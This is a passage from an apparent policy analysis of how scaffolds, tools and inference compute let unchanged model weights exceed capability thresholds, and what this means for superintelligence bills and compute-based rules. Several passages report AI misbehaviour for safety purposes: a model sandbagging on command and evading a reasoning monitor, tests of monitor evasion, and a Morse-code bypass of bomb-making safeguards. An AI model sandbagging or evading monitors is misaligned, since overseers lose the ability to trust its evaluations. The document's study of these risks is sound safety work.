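The lack of verifiers is probably a bigger obstacle, because people may be unable to judge work above human level. A proof checker can still verify a proof, and a stopwatch can still show that one program is faster than another. A clinical trial can confirm that a drug works but may take years, and nobody has a quick way to test whether a long-term strategy is good. Scaffolds could therefore take a model past the best humans in mathematics long before they do so in politics or management.

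Cost matters less for whether unchanged weights could cross the threshold than for how much difference crossing it would make. The definition of superintelligence sets no price limit, but it is hard to say that a system "outperforms" people at a routine task if it needs a month and a million dollars to do it.

Null results from comparisons of good scaffolds, such as METR's, are also evidence against large gains. On software tasks, at least, the easy improvements may already be in common use. But METR compared scaffolds that existed at the time, so its result is much better evidence about another variation on the same loop than about an entirely new technique.

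### Reasons to expect one

The same weights can get very different scores on the same day depending on the set-up, so testing with only one set-up can be very misleading. In Astra's case, the set-up lacked ordinary memory management. Testers now know to check for this, but they may be overlooking something equally simple in other fields.

AI-designed scaffolds could widen the range of fields a system handles well. People would need years to write a good scaffold for every profession, but a model might do it quickly and cheaply. The system could then cover many fields with narrow scaffolds, even if no single scaffold helped everywhere. Ye and colleagues point out that merging specialised scaffolds fills the context and creates conflicting rules, while keeping them separate requires a way to choose between them. Searching automatically for each scaffold also requires tasks with reliable scores.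 Where such tasks exist, Ding and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement came from shortcuts and extra computation.

Inference budgets are likely to keep growing after a test as prices fall. Larger budgets require no new ideas about scaffolds, so they are the most predictable source of later gains, at least in fields such as computer security where extra computation helps.

Improvements to scaffolds, tools and inference compute may add more together than they do separately. Extra compute doesn't help a model that keeps submitting the same answer, but it could help if a scaffold got the model to try something different. Better tools could then help the model recognise which new attempt was right. Experiments that change one thing at a time would miss this effect. Improvements can also overlap. When search and a good set of notes supply the same fact, for example, the total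 gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

Gains from scaffolding also depend on how long people keep working on the same weights. Developers usually move to a new model within months, which leaves little time to discover what the old one could do. If a ban stopped the training of stronger models, developers would have a strong reason to spend years improving the scaffolds around existing ones. The post-release gains seen so far may therefore understate those that would occur under a ban.

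### Whether a model would build its own scaffold during the test

If a test gives a capable model a code sandbox, the model's score may already include most of what later scaffolds could add, because the model can build a search program or a better way to keep notes when it needs one. Astra did something like this when it wrote its own tools for ARC-AGI-3.

The experiment by Ye and colleagues partly tests this. In the minimal scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol could run any command it liked, and its reasoning effort was set to high. On spreadsheets and simulated applications, it did nearly as well there as in the specialised scaffold. In chemistry, it scored 50% in the minimal scaffold and 66% in the specialised one, so it hadn't built itself an equivalent of the specialised scaffold. Having a second copy of the model review its work, without the specialised scaffold's guidance, raised the score only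 to 53%.

Each of these figures comes from a single run on 100 tasks, so the 16-point gap is uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a gap of 25 points on the same tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The specialised scaffold's developers had revised it after studying failures on hundreds of practice tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise needed about two weeks and repeated scores to improve its scaffold. A model that sees each question once in an ordinary test, with a fixed budget, has little opportunity to make such improvements.

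A sandbox also leaves some settings outside the model's control. If the surrounding software deletes the model's private reasoning, the model can't recover it by writing code. It can't start a team of agents unless the sandbox lets it call other copies of itself, and it can't give itself a larger budget or access to a laboratory. The claim is therefore most convincing for tools the model can write in a few minutes, and much weaker for gains from practice, extra computation or access to other systems.

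### Which crossings the evidence supports

The evidence strongly supports the argument that unchanged weights could cross a threshold when the model scores just below it. Ordinary changes to the scaffold, tools or inference compute often add several points, and sometimes chance variation alone could do so. A test result slightly below a threshold therefore gives almost no assurance that systems people later build with the same weights will stay below it.

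The evidence supports the view that a model far below the threshold could cross it in some individual fields with its weights unchanged. The best candidates are fields where the model already has most of the necessary skill but lacks memory, steps or access to a tool, and where results can be reliably checked. Formal mathematics and some computer-security tasks fit well. In fields without a good check, the measured gains have usually been smaller or harder to trust.

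None of these experiments demonstrates the broad case. Most cover only one or two fields, such as games, programming, mathematics or office work, and none compares the same frozen model with the best humans across nearly all cognitive work before and after a change of set-up. The results on universality remove one theoretical objection to such a crossing but don't make it likely. Present models have weaknesses in many fields and seem unlikely to cross the threshold without new training. A crossing would be much more plausible for a future model that was already superhuman in most fields and whose remaining weaknesses could be repaired by memory, tools and more computation.

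## What proposed bans and current rules would test

The bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain both define it by what an AI system can do, and neither appears to propose testing the weights alone. If a new scaffold gave a system the prohibited capabilities, the ban would apply even though nobody had retrained the model. The rules closest to a test of the weights are training-compute thresholds, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, which regulators use to decide which models need closer scrutiny. But many of the precautions and checks in these laws start with training, so they could miss an improvement made only to the scaffold.

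### The American bill and "easily be modified"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.

The wording had changed by the time Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September. The press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" and doesn't mention easy modification. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) links to the full text and gives much the same definition. Both the early and the later versions also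 cover any system able to disempower humanity. The phrase about modification may still be in the bill, since a press release can leave out some of a bill's wording.

The phrase makes a big difference to what a regulator would have to test. Without it, a system is illegal only once it exceeds human performance, and the same model in a weaker scaffold stays legal. With it, the ban also covers a system that is one easy change away. In the notation used earlier, the condition would be

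max C(w, s, t, b) ≥ T,

where the maximum runs over every set-up that someone could easily reach from the present one. No tester can try all of these, so a low score in a few of them would never prove that a system was legal.

Some scaffold changes are clearly easy. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by enabling two settings, and anyone who can program can install a published scaffold. Land's puzzle-solving system is harder to classify, because he built it alone but had already developed the method on earlier models. A scaffold that nobody has invented yet isn't an easy modification, but it becomes one when its inventor publishes the code. A model's legal status could therefore change overnight because of work by people with no connection to its developer.

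Raising the token limit is the easiest change, but it may make the system very expensive to run. The phrase refers to how easy the modification is, not how much the system costs to use, so an expensive system would presumably count. A court might also have to decide whether raising the limit modifies a system or only uses it more. Developers would want to know the answer in advance, because some violations carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

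A definition that requires exceeding people in "most domains" sets a much lower bar than the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks." If a regulator tested 100 kinds of task, a system could meet the first standard by exceeding people at 51 of them. Scaffolds would then have far fewer weaknesses to repair, so they could more plausibly take a system over the threshold without any change to the model's weights. It is unclear from the published summaries whether "human" performance means that of an average person or the best expert.

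#### Precursors and the pause

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign.

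Whether an AI system can modify itself depends heavily on its scaffold. A model that can only write text can't change its own functions, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own code while their weights stayed frozen. A test of the model alone would miss this ability.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release lends this some support by listing hacking around restrictions, creating new viruses and automating AI research among the things AI can already do. If the precursor ban is as broad as Roll Call's description suggests, it could apply to today's systems however far they are from superintelligence.

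The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones.

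The word "modify" presumably covers something besides changes to the weights, because it appears alongside "train" and "fine-tune". If it covers scaffolds, a company would break the law by adding a search tool to a chatbot it had already released. If it doesn't, companies could keep improving the scaffolds around their released models throughout the pause.

After the pause, developers would submit plans before building an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. That approval would be based on the set-ups that exist at the time. The department would also have to monitor leading systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". This monitoring could catch later gains if the department repeats its tests when scaffolds improve, not only when a company trains a new model.

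Both versions of the bill are in committee, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The British bill and a firm that trains nothing

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the nonprofit ControlAI drew up. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The definition that Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill is almost identical to the one in ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but other clauses may have changed before the bill reached Parliament. The clause numbers below are those of the draft.

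Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. Both clauses make most sense when applied to a running system with whatever tools it has, rather than to the weights alone.

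The draft also lists four "precursor skills" whose improvement would indicate that a system is getting closer to superintelligence: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. The system must have the skill "independently", but under clause 5(4) it still counts if people supply resources or access, or carry out the system's instructions. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the definition just by withholding a command line, because a model without tools could still qualify if it could direct a break-in by telling a person what to type.

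Suppose a firm licenses a finished model and never touches the weights, but writes a scaffold that doubles the model's success at breaking into test networks. Its position under the draft would be roughly as follows:

| Clause | What the clause covers | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) and 7(2)(a) | Intentional work designed to improve a precursor skill materially | Applies if the scaffold's purpose is to break into networks |
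| 7(1)(b) and 8 | Reckless disregard of the risk of developing superintelligence | May apply even if the scaffold has another purpose |
| 9 | Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system | Applies only if the finished system meets the definition |
| 12 | Monitoring of those who supply computing capacity | Suppliers may have to record the firm as a customer |
| 13(4)(a) | Filtering of training data | Requires nothing, since the firm has no training data |
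| 13(4)(b) | Training and "other optimisation processes" that reward a precursor skill | Probably requires nothing if people write the scaffold by hand |
| 13(4)(c) | Management of related capabilities that could improve a precursor skill | Could apply, for example to finding bugs |
| 14 | AI systems that carry out AI research with material autonomy | Applies if an AI designs the scaffold without human approval at each stage |
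| 25(5) | Inspection of AI systems with their interfaces and tools | Lets inspectors see the gain |

The firm in the example would probably be guilty under clause 7, because it set out to improve a precursor skill. Guilt would be less certain for a company that wrote a scaffold for ordinary bug fixing. If its scaffold also made the model much better at break-ins, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

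Clause 13(4) would give such a company little guidance. The government would have to prescribe precautions against improving the precursor skills, but the minimum list mostly concerns training, and a company that trains nothing could comply with the first two items without doing anything. The list isn't exhaustive, so the government could add rules on scaffolds. Complying with the prescribed precautions would not by itself protect the company, because a court would also have to consider any further precautions and whether the company had ignored warnings or test results.

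The phrase "other optimisation processes" could cover automatic scaffold search, which optimises by keeping the changes that raise a score, even though the weights never change. If the score measures break-ins, the search favours what the clause is meant to prevent. Such a search might also violate clause 14, because the draft's definition of automated AI research includes designing, testing and optimising AI systems "or their components", and a scaffold is a component on any ordinary reading.

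Under clause 13(2), an improvement is "material" if someone with expertise in evaluating AI judges that the system's capacity has meaningfully increased. The comparison is with the system's own earlier performance, so a company that installed a well-known public scaffold could materially improve its system without advancing what anyone else can do. Under clause 13(3), regulations may name particular tests and thresholds, but the results count as evidence rather than proof.

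Clause 25(5) does more than any other part of the draft to address the problem of testing only a model's weights. Inspectors could demand access to a system "including its interfaces, tools and technical functionality" and run their own tests without the company watching. They would see the product as the company has it, but not the scaffolds that customers build around it. They could visit only when the company had duties under the monitoring clauses or when the government suspected certain offences.

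The draft doesn't cap inference compute. Clause 4 defines compute as the capacity of AI chips to perform operations, so the definition covers chips that only run finished models. Suppliers would record how much capacity each customer receives and, where they know it, the purpose. These records could reveal an unusually large amount of compute used for inference, though Ord expects this kind of monitoring to become less effective as inference spreads across more suppliers and smaller data centres.

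### Thresholds based on training compute

Several laws regulate AI models based on the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a revenue threshold to determine which companies must meet its transparency rules. An executive order by President Biden also used 10²⁶ operations, until the next administration rescinded it.

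These figures contain no allowance for inference compute. Ord set out the problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published in February of that year. As a rule of thumb, he suggested

E = P + 0.7 × I,

where P is the number of tenfold steps in training compute, I is the number of tenfold steps by which someone increases inference compute, and E is the training compute, again in tenfold steps, of a model that would perform equally well. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations has P = 24. With 10,000 times its usual inference compute, I = 4 and E = 26.8, so it would perform about as well as a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, far above both the European and Californian lines.

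By the same rule, the model would need about 27 times its usual inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁵ operations. AISI came close to this in its cyber tests when it raised the token limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. But 0.7 is roughly the middle of an uncertain range, and the rule stops working when extra computation stops helping. Ord doubted that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute.

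DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, shows that a model below the European training-compute threshold can perform as well as a leading model of its time. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026) puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold, and notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1's developers trained it to reason at length, so it isn't an example of adding inference to an ordinary model after its test.

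#### Why the thresholds leave out inference

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and the figure doesn't depend on how people later use the model. Inference compute varies by task, and the developer of a model with public weights may never learn how much its users use. Ord says that the present approach regulates "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that included inference would depend on both the model and its use, so the same model could exceed it for some users but not others.

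Adding the two kinds of compute together wouldn't work either, because a run large enough to transform a model's performance on a hard task would hardly change the total. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A run of 100 million tokens, the limit in some of AISI's longest exercises, therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0002% of the European threshold.

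Caparelli Piochi warns that an agent's combined inference compute can far exceed its model's training compute. The model in this example would have to produce 50 trillion tokens to reach even 10²⁵ operations. A popular model might produce that many across all its users, but that total would measure its popularity rather than its capability on any one task.

If a company uses a model to generate data and then trains on them, the inference compute counts towards a training-compute threshold, as Ord points out, but the same compute used to search for a better scaffold does not. Systems that combine several models raise a similar difficulty, because three models that are each below the threshold may do better together than one model above it. A threshold for "systems", as in the American bill, would have to specify whether to add up the models' training compute.

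#### The case for keeping them

Between February and October 2025, Ord softened his view of how much inference scaling undermines these thresholds. He first argued that it threatened to break the whole approach. He later wrote that it "complicates" the approach, but that governments need not abandon it. Models trained with a lot of compute can also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be built on them. The thresholds also let a regulator concentrate on a few developers and leave most of the industry alone.

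On this view, training compute is a first filter. A model above the threshold gets a closer examination, which may find that it poses little risk. Article 51 of the European law lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, so Caparelli Piochi's claim that the thresholds treat training compute as a sufficient proxy for capability is too strong for that law. Ord notes that this power would let Europe rely more on capability tests that assume a large inference budget, whereas SB 53 as passed would not.

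The filter still matters a great deal, because a model that falls below it may never reach the second stage. The AI Office would need a reason to examine a model like R1 before designating it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ operations for models trained to use long reasoning. He admits that this would complicate the rules and blur the clear boundary that makes thresholds useful. Such training is now common among leading models, so the change would come close to lowering the threshold for all of them.

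### Evaluation in the second stage

Models above the European threshold must undergo evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models, requires developers to account for inference compute in these evaluations. A developer that tested a reasoning model only on immediate answers would not meet this requirement.

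This is much closer to a test of the deployed system than to a weight-level test. Its value depends on how large a budget the tester assumes and on what happens when a better scaffold appears a year later. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a pattern in safety frameworks of re-assessing a model only after new training. A developer that does this may test the model thoroughly at launch but not again as its scaffold and tools improve and its budget grows.

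Caparelli Piochi proposes two additions to the Code on reasoning budgets. Developers would declare the largest budget a user can set for a single call, and they would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum as well as at lower settings. He argues that neither needs a research breakthrough, because developers already control these settings on their own servers. A third proposal would have developers keep records of a model's reasoning in high-risk uses so that auditors could examine it.

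Testing at the declared maximum would miss some of the largest gains, because that maximum applies to each call rather than to the whole task. Huang and Yang's Olympiad system, for example, stayed within Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit for each call and gained by making many calls, so a single-call test at the maximum setting would have looked complete but missed what the scaffold added. Caparelli Piochi warns that single-call tests miss behaviour that emerges from combinations of reasoning, tools and retrieval, but a budget for the whole run would suit that problem better than a maximum for each call.

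Developers can't enforce even that budget once they have published a model's weights, because users run the model on their own computers. For these models, Caparelli Piochi suggests that developers disclose the budget in the documentation instead. A regulator could then see what budget the developer had tested, but someone else could still use a hundred times as much.

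## Testing for gains that come after the test

A test result goes out of date when someone improves the scaffold, adds a tool or allows more computation. Testers can try more set-ups and more computation at the start to find a higher score. Regulators can act while the score is still below the level they consider dangerous, order new tests when the system changes, or limit the computation anyone may use. Of these measures, only the margin below the danger level is meant to cover scaffolds nobody has invented yet, and there is little evidence on how wide it should be.

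### Trying several scaffolds

The tester runs the model in several scaffolds, including the developer's own, and keeps the best score. This reduces the risk of underestimating a model because it was tested in a scaffold that suits it badly, which can happen even with the developer's scaffold. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The two sets of tasks differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but a tester who used only Codex would have badly underestimated the model.

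Keeping the best score also overstates capability, because that score is partly luck. As a check on its task suite, METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. It was about 10 hours, and METR doubts that any real agent with one attempt per task could come close. The error grows as a tester tries more scaffolds. Testers can avoid most of it by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

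Outside testers may also lack techniques that the developer knows about. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any method or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when the company told it to do badly. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its private reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to. If a model did, trying more scaffolds might not reveal it.

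### Raising the budget and extending the curve

Testers can also raise the token limit until the score stops improving. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in any evaluation, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A plateau like this holds only for the scaffold tested, and a better scaffold could raise it.

If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the tester can extend the curve. Suppose the score is S at budget b, and every tenfold increase in the budget adds m points. The system would then reach the threshold T at a budget of

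b* = b × 10^((T − S)/m).

A model that scores 50% with 10 million tokens and gains 10 points per tenfold increase would reach 80% with 10 billion. At $10 for 50 million tokens, roughly the cost of AISI's long runs, one attempt would cost $2,000. Plenty of people could afford that for a dangerous capability. But if the gain were 5 points instead of 10, reaching 80% would take 10 trillion tokens and $2 million. A small error in the slope can therefore change the estimated cost a thousandfold, and the curve may bend long before the model reaches 80%.

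### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a programming test are not the same amount of progress. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues converted improvements into training compute. If an enhanced model trained with compute C performs like an unenhanced one trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is

C′/C.

Ideally, both models belong to the same family and make the best use of their training compute. Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for small models that beat larger ones with the help of an enhancement. Toolformer, for example, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and it beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Its gain on those questions was therefore more than 20. It gained nothing on translation, although it had a translation tool.

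| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 |
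| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | Over 10 on short programs | None | 80 |
| A verifier that picks one of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific texts | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

The paper found that most enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Both figures are lower bounds, not the ends of a range. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated the finding as "approximately" five times, which omits that five was a lower bound.

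The estimates date from 2023 and have serious weaknesses, most of which Davidson and colleagues list themselves. Some of the larger models had made poor use of their training compute, which made them too easy to beat. The gain from chain of thought was smaller when Davidson and colleagues estimated it again with newer models. Researchers also tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well. One estimate for mathematics was 1.2 million, but such a huge gain may only mean that more training hardly helps on that benchmark.

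The measure is hardest to apply to agents. If no bare model can do a task, no amount of training compute C′ would match the agent, and the ratio is undefined. The measure therefore fails for many of the scaffolds that a regulator would most want to account for.

Only three methods in the table, few-shot prompting, chain of thought and LATS, involve no training, and all three increase the compute needed for each use. Davidson and colleagues found that making 1,000 times as many attempts at programming problems improved performance more than using 100 times the training compute. Ord's later rule of thumb gives about 126 times for the same increase in attempts, which is compatible with their estimate.

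#### Later estimates

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to the first reasoning models. Its researchers fitted a curve of benchmark scores against training compute for ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. On graduate-level science questions, matching OpenAI's o1 would have taken about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute. Across the models and benchmarks they compared, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed practically no improvement.

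Only part of this gain applies to a finished model, because Epoch AI's researchers attributed about half of it to training. If a tenfold gain is the product of two equal factors, each is about 3.2, and only the factor from longer reasoning is available without changing the weights.

A regulator would also need to know how fast such gains accumulate. Eli and Joel, working for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, extended Davidson and colleagues' data to estimate a trend. They describe their results as very rough and conclude that the existing data are insufficient and new experiments are needed.

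### What a modest effort added in 2024

In 2024, METR directly measured the effect of elicitation work on agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The agents attempted 195 tasks, such as setting up a simple web server or repairing a faulty one, with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task. Scores had levelled off by that limit.

The original GPT-4, before OpenAI's post-training, completed 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second copy of the model to choose the best of eight proposed actions. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the uncertainty was about 6 points either way, so the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

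OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. Post-training changes the weights, however, so the 8-point gain is the better guide to what someone could add to a finished model. METR tentatively concluded that dramatically improving an agent isn't easy once its developer has trained it competently for such work. Two public scaffolds, including the popular AutoGPT, did worse than METR's simplest one.

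METR still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had tried only some of the obvious techniques. A different way of handling memory later raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at maximum effort. A margin of 8 points would have been far too small for that benchmark, though it might have been about right for ordinary software tasks.

### How wide a margin

A safety margin triggers restrictions before a model reaches the level of concern. One form of margin can be a lower pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. The 10% mark allows for repeated attempts in particular, since 22 independent attempts with a perfect checker turn a 10% chance of success into a 90% chance.

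A margin can also cover a period of time. METR used past growth in time horizons and the uncertainty in its own measurements to estimate a worst case for the models OpenAI might have by April 2026. It estimated a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times what it had measured. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the dangers it was considering, which were AI automating AI research or surviving independently of people. The estimate covered new models as well as new scaffolds, but only for about six months and if the trend held. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large training run could break that trend.

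For a law based on training compute, the margin would be a factor. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose lawmakers decide that nobody should have a system as capable as an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If later enhancements could be worth five times the training compute, the line has to fall to

10²⁶ / 5 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If they could be worth twenty times as much, it has to fall to 5 × 10²⁴.

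The first of these lines matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By June 2025, more than 30 models had reached that scale. The second line is half the European threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 would fall just below it. A margin wide enough to be safe may therefore rule out models that people already use, including some that have been given new scaffolds for years without coming near superintelligence.

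The right factor also depends on what the law is meant to prevent. A law aimed at a single dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, needs a wide margin, because the gain in one field can be well above 20. For a broad superintelligence threshold, the fields that gain least limit the system, so Toolformer's gain of 20 on arithmetic would matter much less than its gain of 1 on translation.

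Wide margins are much easier to defend when crossing the threshold leads to closer examination instead of a ban, because a false alarm then only requires the developer to run a round of tests.

### Retesting when the system changes

Retesting replaces a guess about future gains with a measurement. It works best when one company controls the system and knows what has changed. OpenAI published its safety report on Astra on 3 September 2026 and on 29 September added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. The company had been less thorough with GPT-5 in 2025. It did not repeat its safety evaluations for the model's "pro" setting, which used extra computation in parallel, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting strong proxies.

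A retesting rule needs triggers that an inspector can check, such as a tenfold increase in the available budget, or access to a command line or a new memory system. It would also help to run a short standard test regularly and a full one whenever the score rises by more than a fixed amount, because then nobody would have to foresee which change will matter.

Developers can't test scaffolds they never see. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies monitor what customers send to a model and what it returns, and restrict features or the rate of use when an enhancement looks risky. Good monitoring would reduce the need for a wide safety margin, but it isn't possible once the weights are public.

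### Testing the product people use

The tester can also run the finished product, with the memory, tools and budget that customers get. On ARC-AGI-3, this would have produced Astra's higher score. Testing the product also makes clear what the result applies to. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't state the set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration.

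But a product also includes safeguards, which can hide what the model is able to do. A filter that blocks questions about viruses lowers the score on a virology test, but anyone who gets past the filter can still use the model's ability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological skills for OpenAI, therefore ran its capability tests with the product's filters off. A thorough assessment tests both the product as sold, to see what ordinary customers get, and the unrestricted model, to see what a determined attacker might get.

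Even then, the test covers one product on one day, and not the products that customers build on the same model.

### Limits on inference compute

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes capping inference compute in *Keep the Future Human*. A cap on the compute used for each task would simplify testing, because a tester could run the model at the cap and know that no lawful user would exceed it.

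It is hard to decide what to cap. Suppose a company uses a model with 100 billion weights to serve a million people at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second. The service performs about 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the law permits that total, the company could use all its chips on a single problem and generate 50 million tokens a second. A cap on the total rate low enough to prevent this would shut down ordinary services. A cap on each task would not affect those services, but users could divide one large task into many small ones, and an inspector would have to recognise that the small tasks belong together.

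A cap also doesn't prevent improvements in how efficiently a system uses computation. Astra's memory features raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 while roughly halving the number of tokens it used. A system improved in this way would do more within the same budget set by the law, so it would still need retesting.

### Elicitation in 2026

OpenAI tried a variety of scaffolds and prompts on Astra and describes the results as a "lower bound". It warns that longer runs, fine-tuning or other scaffolds could bring out more capability, but doesn't estimate how much. In its computer security tests, it plotted several scores against tokens used and gave the model repeated attempts. In one test, Astra had to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and it earned full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ran code of the attacker's choice. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI suspects that the model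 had seen some of the flaws in training.

How a tester counts refusals can decide a test's outcome. Astra refused many questions on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored 63.3%, below the expert level of 80% that OpenAI uses as a threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This provides a kind of safety margin by assuming that the model could have correctly answered every question it refused, but it doesn't allow for future scaffolds.

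A wider margin would have changed some results. On a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600 for OpenAI's highest level of biological risk. A 15% margin would have lowered the threshold to 0.51, below the scores of both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529. Astra was much further below the thresholds on the three other tests OpenAI used for that level.

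Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.8 partly by concluding that it didn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison saves work, but if the company underestimated the stronger model, the error also affects its assessment of Opus 4.8. Six days after publishing its report, Anthropic corrected the stated budget for one evaluation from one million tokens to no limit. Without the correction, a reader could have expected a larger budget to raise the score, even though the model had already run without a token limit.

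Outside testers often have little time. The UK's AISI examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but OpenAI says AISI could not complete the tests that involved agents. OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on a medical benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

Company policies give only limited assurance that practice will improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who wrote the paper, argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard to tell whether a margin is wide enough.

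### Scaffolds that nobody has invented

No tester can run a model in a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* goes further and concludes that tests can't rule out a given harmful capability even today. It mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release.

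Later models make the problem worse, because they can write scaffolds for earlier ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself with scaffolds that stronger models wrote for it. Its own scaffolds improved its scores, but it scored highest with the stronger models' scaffolds. Testers who ask a model to build its own best scaffold would therefore miss some of the gain that later models' scaffolds could add. But the best scaffolds turned regularities in the benchmark into ordinary code, so part of the gain might disappear on other work.

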